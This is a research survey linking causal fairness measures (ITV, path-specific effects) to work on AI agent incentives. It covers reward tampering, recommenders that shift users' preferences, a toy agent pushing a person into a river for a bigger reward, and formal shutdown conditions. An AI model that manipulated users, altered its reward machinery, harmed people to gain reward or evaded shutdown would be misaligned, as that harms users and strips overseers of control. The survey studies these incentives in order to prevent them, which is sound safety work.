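ITV combines all the paths between the attribute and the prediction, which can hide a problem on one of them. Suppose a model learns to imitate human reviewers who score CVs, but sees only each applicant's degree. The reviewers value maths and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men are 80% of the maths graduates, and women are 80% of the statistics graduates. Under squared error, the model predicts the average score for each degree:

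maths: 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6

statistics: 5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 4.4

With equal numbers of men and women, the gap falls from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's, so ITV is −1.28, an improvement by that measure. But the model marks down statistics, which the reviewers valued as highly as maths, only because more women study it. An auditor who considers degree a reasonable criterion might label the path gender → degree → predicted score as fair and approve the model.

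To detect such cases, Ashurst and colleagues define the path-specific introduced effect (PSIE):

PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|,

where PSE is the path-specific effect along the chosen paths. Through degree, gender has no effect on the reviewers' scores and an effect of 0.72 on the model's, so the introduced effect is 0.72. The same thing can happen when the labels are fair. If men score higher because they have more coding experience, and the job requires coding, a model that sees only degrees will still mark down statistics.

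*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in general terms. When label bias depends only on group membership, a model learns more of that bias if its inputs reveal more about who belongs to which group.

Plečko and Bareinboim found a comparable gap in real data. In their COMPAS analysis, race had no statistically significant direct effect on recorded reoffending, but it did have a significant direct effect on the company's risk score.

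This is a problem for methods that block unfair paths. Ashurst and colleagues say that Chiappa's 2019 method and Nabi and Shpitser's both assume the model has the same causal structure as the data, then reduce the effects along unfair paths. Suppose the CV model is linear and also receives gender, and a developer forces gender's direct effect to zero during training. Degree is then the only variable left to explain the scores, so the model gives statistics graduates 4.4 again, and the effect moves from a path labelled unfair to one labelled fair.

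The warning applies less strongly to Chiappa's method, which models the data first and corrects the predictions afterwards. In this example it would learn that degree has no effect and gender has an effect of 2, and then give everyone a man's score of 6. Ashurst and colleagues say only that methods without a training constraint on the unfair effect might still carry some risk. The risk seems greatest when the fitted model cannot separate gender from degree, for instance because the data include very few women with maths degrees.

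Adding gender as a feature, the remedy for the music test, makes sense only when the labels are fair. Here it would be a mistake unless something else corrected the direct effect, because the model would reproduce the reviewers' scores exactly, with 6 for men and 4 for women. ITV would be zero, but the gap would grow from 0.72 to 2.

Even in the music example, the remedy closes the gap by using a direct effect of gender to offset the bias of the initial test. With men as the baseline, gender's direct effect on the prediction is about +0.038, and its effect through the test is about −0.043. The labels contain neither effect, so both count as introduced. An auditor who considers every direct effect unfair would reject the model.

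### The path-specific theorem and the 2021 deferral

Under an arbitrary loss, a graph permits a model in which every optimal predictor has a positive path-specific introduced effect (PSIE) if and only if at least one of the chosen paths is a directed path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction that reaches the prediction through a requisite feature. If none is, some optimal predictor has a path-specific effect of zero, which cannot exceed the effect on the label.

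This comes close to the path-specific criterion that Everitt and colleagues left for later in 2021, although the joint paper does not present it that way. Suppose the chosen paths lead to the prediction but not to the label. The second term in the PSIE is then zero, so the measure reduces to the size of the path-specific effect on the prediction. If the chosen paths are those judged unfair, the theorem can be used to determine whether training could reward an effect along them. If they are all the directed paths from the attribute to the prediction, the graphical condition is the same as the one for a response incentive.

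This can change the result for the 2021 grade predictor, whose only path from race to a requisite feature is race → high school → predicted grade. Under the 2021 theorem, there is a possible incentive for counterfactual unfairness whether or not anyone considers that path fair. The 2022 theorem lets a university that considers the path fair leave it out of the chosen set, in which case the test shows no possible incentive.

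The match is inexact because the PSIE is based on a population average, so it doesn't provide the individual guarantee that Kusner and colleagues wanted.

Ashurst and colleagues leave open whether losses such as squared error allow a stricter test when the chosen paths lead to both the label and the prediction. Plečko and Bareinboim, who cite Chiappa's 2019 paper but not the joint one, prove a relevant result for their standard fairness graph. If the optimal squared-error score uses the sensitive attribute and all other recorded covariates, the attribute's direct, indirect and spurious effects on the score each equal those on the label, so training adds nothing to any of the three. This result doesn't apply to the CV model, which doesn't receive gender.

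### How often an incentive appears

The theorems show that introduced unfairness is possible in a given graph, but not how common it is. To estimate this, Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-variable models with PyCID, a software library for causal influence diagrams. They drew 1,000 models that met the condition for arbitrary losses and 1,000 that met the stricter one. ITV exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the first group under zero-one loss, and in 16% of the second under a loss that rewards predicting the expected label. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference.

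They describe this as a large proportion, but it also means that at least 80% of the models flagged by the graph had negligible ITV or none, even with a cut-off as low as 0.01. Random probabilities may not resemble those in hiring or lending, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a warning about a real system would be correct.

The main limitation stated in the paper is that a graph can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one without data. ITV is easy to estimate from recorded predictions, labels and sensitive attributes, but estimating the PSIE usually requires the causal graph and sometimes the exact functions in it. As in 2021, ruling out an incentive does not guarantee that a trained system will be free of the effect, because training may not find the optimal predictor that avoids it. The graphs are therefore most useful before a system exists, or when an outsider cannot see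 its outputs.

### Judging the objective instead

Later work has focused more on what a fairness test should examine than on whether the theorems are correct. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) cite the joint paper for its conditions on amplified disparities, then use value of information to judge the objective itself.

They consider an employer who chooses staff from their applications and wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of each person's work and the hours they work. Parental leave, the sensitive attribute, reduces those hours. The employer can partly predict leave from an applicant's age and gender. But future leave has no causal effect on the application, so every policy based on the application passes a causal test, including one that screens out likely parents.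 The PSIE would not detect this either. ITV might detect it, since it requires only a correlation.

Jørgensen and colleagues ask the modeller to name essential features, meaning those that are legitimate to use even if they correlate strongly with the sensitive attribute. An objective is unfair if someone who already knew the essential features could do better by also learning the attribute:

max E[U] using F and A > max E[U] using F alone,

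where F is the essential features and U the utility. If quality of work is the only essential feature, the employer's objective fails, because knowing who will take leave helps to predict hours. Measuring hours relative to the average for people with the same leave status removes the incentive.

This revives the observation incentive of 2019, but the new test is applied as if the decision-maker knew only the essential features. A proxy among the real inputs, such as an address, therefore cannot hide the problem.

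They treated the charge degree (misdemeanour or felony) as the only essential feature in the COMPAS data, added a penalty for predicting high risk for black defendants, and tuned the penalty until race no longer helped. The average predicted risk fell from 0.56 to 0.44 for black defendants and stayed at 0.43 for white defendants. The squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for a model that gives everyone the same prediction.

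The size of that correction depends on which features are considered essential, and this choice is as disputable as the labelling of paths. Someone who also counted prior offences as essential would probably find that race added less, and so make a smaller correction.

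## Path-specific objectives for agents and the separate research that followed, 2022–2026

The 2022 conference proceedings that included the joint paper also included a second paper by Carey and Everitt that used path-specific effects to address manipulation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) return to the recommender that gains clicks by making its users more predictable. A better reward function is hard to write here because someone would have to decide which preferences users ought to have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose training the agent to ignore any reward it gains by influencing those preferences.

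### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an environment "delicate state" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. One example is a person's political beliefs. Another is the price of an asset, since deliberately moving it may be illegal market manipulation. A third is the machinery that computes the agent's reward, because an agent that altered it could also switch off the penalty for altering it.

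Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration, ā a default action and U the total reward. Ordinary training maximises E[U(a, Z(a))]. The path-specific objective is

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where Z(ā) is the delicate state as it would have developed after the default action. Subtracting E[U(ā)], which doesn't depend on a, gives the effect of the action along every path that avoids Z. This has the same form as Chiappa's expression for the direct path at Berkeley, with Z in place of department choice. In the modified graph no path leads from the action to Z, so the 2021 test finds no instrumental control incentive there.

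In their worked example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself, and then take the short route. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10.

A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person stayed in their current position on the path, even after a push. Pushing and then taking the short route therefore earns 0, because the person still counts as being in the way. The long route earns 1, so the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues trained both agents without a penalty for pushing, then also scored them with a penalty of 11. The ordinary agent scored −1 and the path-specific agent scored 1.

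They then made the path-specific agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. Once the person was in the river, the objective applied from that position, and the agent used the short route. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and its score with the hidden penalty was 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, but it means the agent can benefit from harm it has caused, provided the harm was not a means to that benefit.

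The designer has to choose a default for the delicate state. The most principled option is to simulate what would happen to it under a policy that people trust. Easier options are to model how the state usually changes or to freeze it at its present value. The 2021 redesign of the recommender used the last approach, rewarding clicks predicted from the user's original preferences. Several earlier proposals for preventing reward tampering are also versions of the path-specific objective with different defaults.

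When the objective covers more than one time step, no experiment can measure it without further assumptions. Suppose a recommendation makes users more loyal, and loyalty affects later clicks both directly and by changing what users like. The objective counts only the direct effect, so the calculation needs loyalty to take its new value on the direct route and its old value on the route through preferences, in the same run. A simulator can do this, but even complete records would not be enough to measure the objective. In the Berkeley case, the obstacle was a missing variable, such as family wealth. Carey notes in his thesis that Micah Carroll and colleagues found assumptions under which long histories of a user's behaviour reveal the necessary preferences.

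### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on an existing simulation of content recommendation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click, and a click makes that type of user more likely to come back. Users also become more interested in the topics they see. The simulation trains a population of recommenders and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best.

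Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences, but not loyalty, as the delicate state, since building loyalty through good service seems acceptable. They changed only the score that determines which recommenders are copied, computing it as if preferences had followed the default. Across 100 runs, all three kinds of default reduced the drift in preferences over 2,000 training steps. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

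Users' preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random shifted them, because users came to like what they saw. An accurate recommender shifts preferences faster because it shows people the same topics more often. The path-specific objective removes the reward for changing preferences, but recommendations still affect them.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. One bad outcome shows that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability. They also acknowledge that the method, like the 2021 redesign, does not protect users whose favourite content today would radicalise them.

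For evidence that recommenders can shift preferences unintentionally, Carey cites *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), which Chiappa co-wrote. His impact incentive covers such side effects. A variable W has one, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c,

where δ measures distance and c is a chosen threshold. A graph permits this whenever the decision affects both W and the utility, even if W has no effect on the utility itself.

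Another remedy is an impact measure, which penalises the agent for that distance. Carey points out that the penalty creates an instrumental control incentive, because the agent gains by holding preferences in place. A recommender with an impact measure might suppress extremist posts to keep its users' political views from changing. With a path-specific objective, it would let users change their minds, for better or worse. In the conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) summarise the choice as trying to avoid change or not trying to cause it. The impact measure makes more sense when the designers can say what the delicate state should look like, but if they can, it is less clear that the state was delicate.

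### The relation to path-specific fairness

Path-specific fairness blocks influence that runs from a sensitive attribute into a decision, whereas a path-specific objective blocks influence that runs from a decision, through delicate state, to reward. Chiappa's correction changes the decision itself, so if her causal model is right, gender no longer affects the decision along the unfair path. A path-specific objective changes only which effects of the agent's decisions count toward its reward, so it needs a stability assumption that has no counterpart in her method.

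Both methods leave the moral choice to people. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing the delicate state is a complicated ethical decision, and they offer no procedure for making it.

The similarity does not show that one method came from the other. Farquhar and colleagues take path-specific effects from Pearl's 2001 work and cite neither Chiappa nor any paper devoted to fairness. They cite the 2021 incentives paper, but for its analysis of control. Their closest reference is a paper by Razieh Nabi and colleagues on choosing medical treatments. Nabi also co-developed the fairness method that Chiappa compared with her own. Carey and Everitt knew Chiappa's work by then, but their paper with Farquhar credits only the older causal literature that both methods use.

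### Fairness in the incentives group's later work

The group continued to use fairness to explain its ideas. The 2023 tutorial introduces incentives through fairness before turning to manipulation and shutdown. Carey and colleagues take a CV-screening example from the joint paper, label its paths fair or unfair, and cite Chiappa among the sources for path-specific fairness. They then distinguish auditing a finished model from auditing a training procedure. The first involves choosing a fairness measure and computing it in a causal model, while the second involves checking, as in 2021, whether every optimal policy violates that measure.

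Chiappa's criterion could serve as the measure in this general recipe. However, the tutorial works through the 2021 graphical result for counterfactual fairness, even though the joint paper had by then supplied a path-specific theorem. In his thesis, Carey draws the connection that the joint paper left unstated, crediting that paper with establishing an incentive criterion that corresponds to path-specific effects, for diagrams with a single decision.

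In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt and colleagues write that gender should not influence a hiring decision, at least along particular paths, and ask what to conclude if it does so only through a person's degree. They also call a formal understanding of proxies an open question, because value of information and response incentives are only clues to when a system uses one variable as a stand-in for another. In the joint paper's CV example, the model marks down statistics graduates because their degree suggests that they are women. Gender has both value of information and a response incentive here, but it could also have both if the reviewers cared about gender and preferred mathematics for its own sake, so neither concept isolates the part of the degree's influence that comes from its use as a proxy for gender.

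Carey gives fairness a larger role in his 2024 thesis, where he uses it as a precedent for research on the controllability of AI systems. Researchers first defined fairness statistically, then causally, then path by path, and designed algorithms to meet each definition. Carey asks whether they could do the same for controllability, which is also causal because an overseer's instructions must affect what the system does.

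His own specification concerns shutdown. Let H = 0 mean that the overseer orders a shutdown, S = 0 that the system shuts down, U the benefit to the overseer, and o what the overseer observes. The conditions are

obedience: if H = 0, then S = 0;

vigilance: if E[U | o] < E[U with S = 0 | o], then H = 0;

caution: E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0. If a vigilant overseer lets the system run, running is expected to be at least as good as stopping. If the overseer orders a stop, an obedient system stops. On average, the overseer therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. Vigilance is the hardest condition to meet, because the overseer may depend on the system for the information needed to judge it. One open problem Carey lists is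 how to give the system an incentive to provide that information.

Carey cites Chiappa when recounting the Berkeley case and attributes the disparity to applicants freely choosing different departments. Chiappa and Isaac had already pointed out that social pressure may shape such choices.

Carey acknowledges that few researchers had used the incentive models in practical experiments by 2024, partly because a path-specific objective requires either access to the agent's own causal model or knowledge of how users' preferences would change naturally. He also acknowledges that measuring an incentive's strength requires assumptions that experiments cannot check, because the definitions compare what happens in two incompatible versions of the same situation.

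Another difficulty, which Carey credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is deciding what to draw as the agent. In Q-learning, a system estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is drawn as the agent, its effect on the next state of the world can be a means to reward, and the graph shows an instrumental control incentive. If the agent is only the component that picks the highest estimate, the same effect is a side effect and the graph shows no such incentive. The system and any harm it does are the same in both cases, so the absence of an incentive in the graph is reassuring only if there are good reasons for drawing the agent that way.

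### World models and goals

The incentive tests assume a causal model and a known goal. Everitt's later work with Jonathan Richens, also at DeepMind, examines both assumptions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* addresses the first by studying agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. An agent is δ-robust if its expected utility stays within δ of the best possible under any change to one or more of the environment's mechanisms. Carey and colleagues present the main theorem in the tutorial. If δ = 0, an observer who sees how the agent responds to each change can reconstruct the true causal graph and its probabilities. If δ is small, the observer can reconstruct an approximate version.

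This may answer the objection that nobody knows the graph, since a sufficiently capable agent must have learned it. Carey doubts that the result helps much in practice. Real systems don't adapt to every possible change, and whatever they know may be spread over millions of weights. Also, the theorem covers the effects of interventions, whereas response incentives and path-specific objectives depend on counterfactuals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) continues this work by arguing that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

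Language models made the question of goals pressing, because no one writes down a utility function that describes all their behaviour. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measure how far a model pursues a task given the abilities that the task requires. Their measure distinguishes a model that lacks a necessary skill from one that has the skill but fails to use it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness differs from performance and carries over between tasks.

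Inferring an unknown goal from behaviour is harder. Alexis Bellot, Richens and Everitt proved in 2025 that an observer's inferences are strictly limited when the agent's internal model differs from the real environment, or when conditions change. This is a problem for incentive analysis, whose tests predict behaviour from a stated objective. When the objective is missing, the result limits how well anyone can infer it from behaviour.

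### Chiappa's later research

Chiappa leads the Causal Intelligence team at Google DeepMind. Her fairness research has moved from correcting predictions towards choosing actions and examining training data. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023), with Limor Gultchin and colleagues, is about designing policies that control disparities in outcomes. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024), with Jessica Schrouff and colleagues, is about a common remedy, rebalancing training data to remove an unwanted correlation. Whether this works depends on the causal graph behind the data. Like the joint paper, the 2024 paper examines what a training procedure will do before anyone relies on the model.

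Another strand is causal Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the intervention that most improves an outcome when each experiment is expensive. A causal graph narrows the interventions worth trying, and a statistical model of their effects helps choose the next experiment. Slides from DeepMind describe an extension to soft interventions, which change the function that determines a variable instead of setting the variable to a fixed value. For example, a medical study could search for a rule that sets each patient's dose by blood pressure, instead of one dose for everybody.

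Such a rule would be a policy in Everitt's diagrams. Chiappa and her co-authors run experiments to find a good policy, while the incentives group studies what all the best policies have in common.

The two groups also share a collaborator, Alexis Bellot. ML Anthology's page on Bellot lists two papers at the same machine-learning conference in 2025. The one with Chiappa is about automatically discovering better search rules for Bayesian optimisation, and the one with Richens and Everitt is the paper on inferring goals from behaviour. Neither continues the joint work on unfairness.

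### The two programmes compared

| | Chiappa's work on fairness | The incentives research |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a sensitive attribute affect this decision along an unfair path? | What does the objective reward a system for responding to or controlling? |
| What must be known | The causal graph, and enough data to estimate its functions | The causal graph, the objective and what the system observes |
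| Who supplies the value judgement | Whoever labels the paths and chooses the baseline group | Whoever decides which attributes are sensitive, which states are delicate and which incentives are acceptable |
| Output | A corrected prediction for a particular person | A verdict on a training setup, sometimes with a new objective |
| Systems studied | Mainly predictors used in areas such as admissions, credit and criminal justice | Predictors, recommenders, agents that people may need to shut down and, later, language models |

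The incentives research needs less information than Chiappa's fairness method only when a developer is diagnosing a problem. The arrows in a causal diagram can be enough to rule out an incentive to manipulate users. But removing such an incentive with a path-specific objective requires an estimate of what users' preferences would have been under the default action. Like the corrected department choice in Chiappa's work, this is a counterfactual that can't be calculated from the arrows alone.
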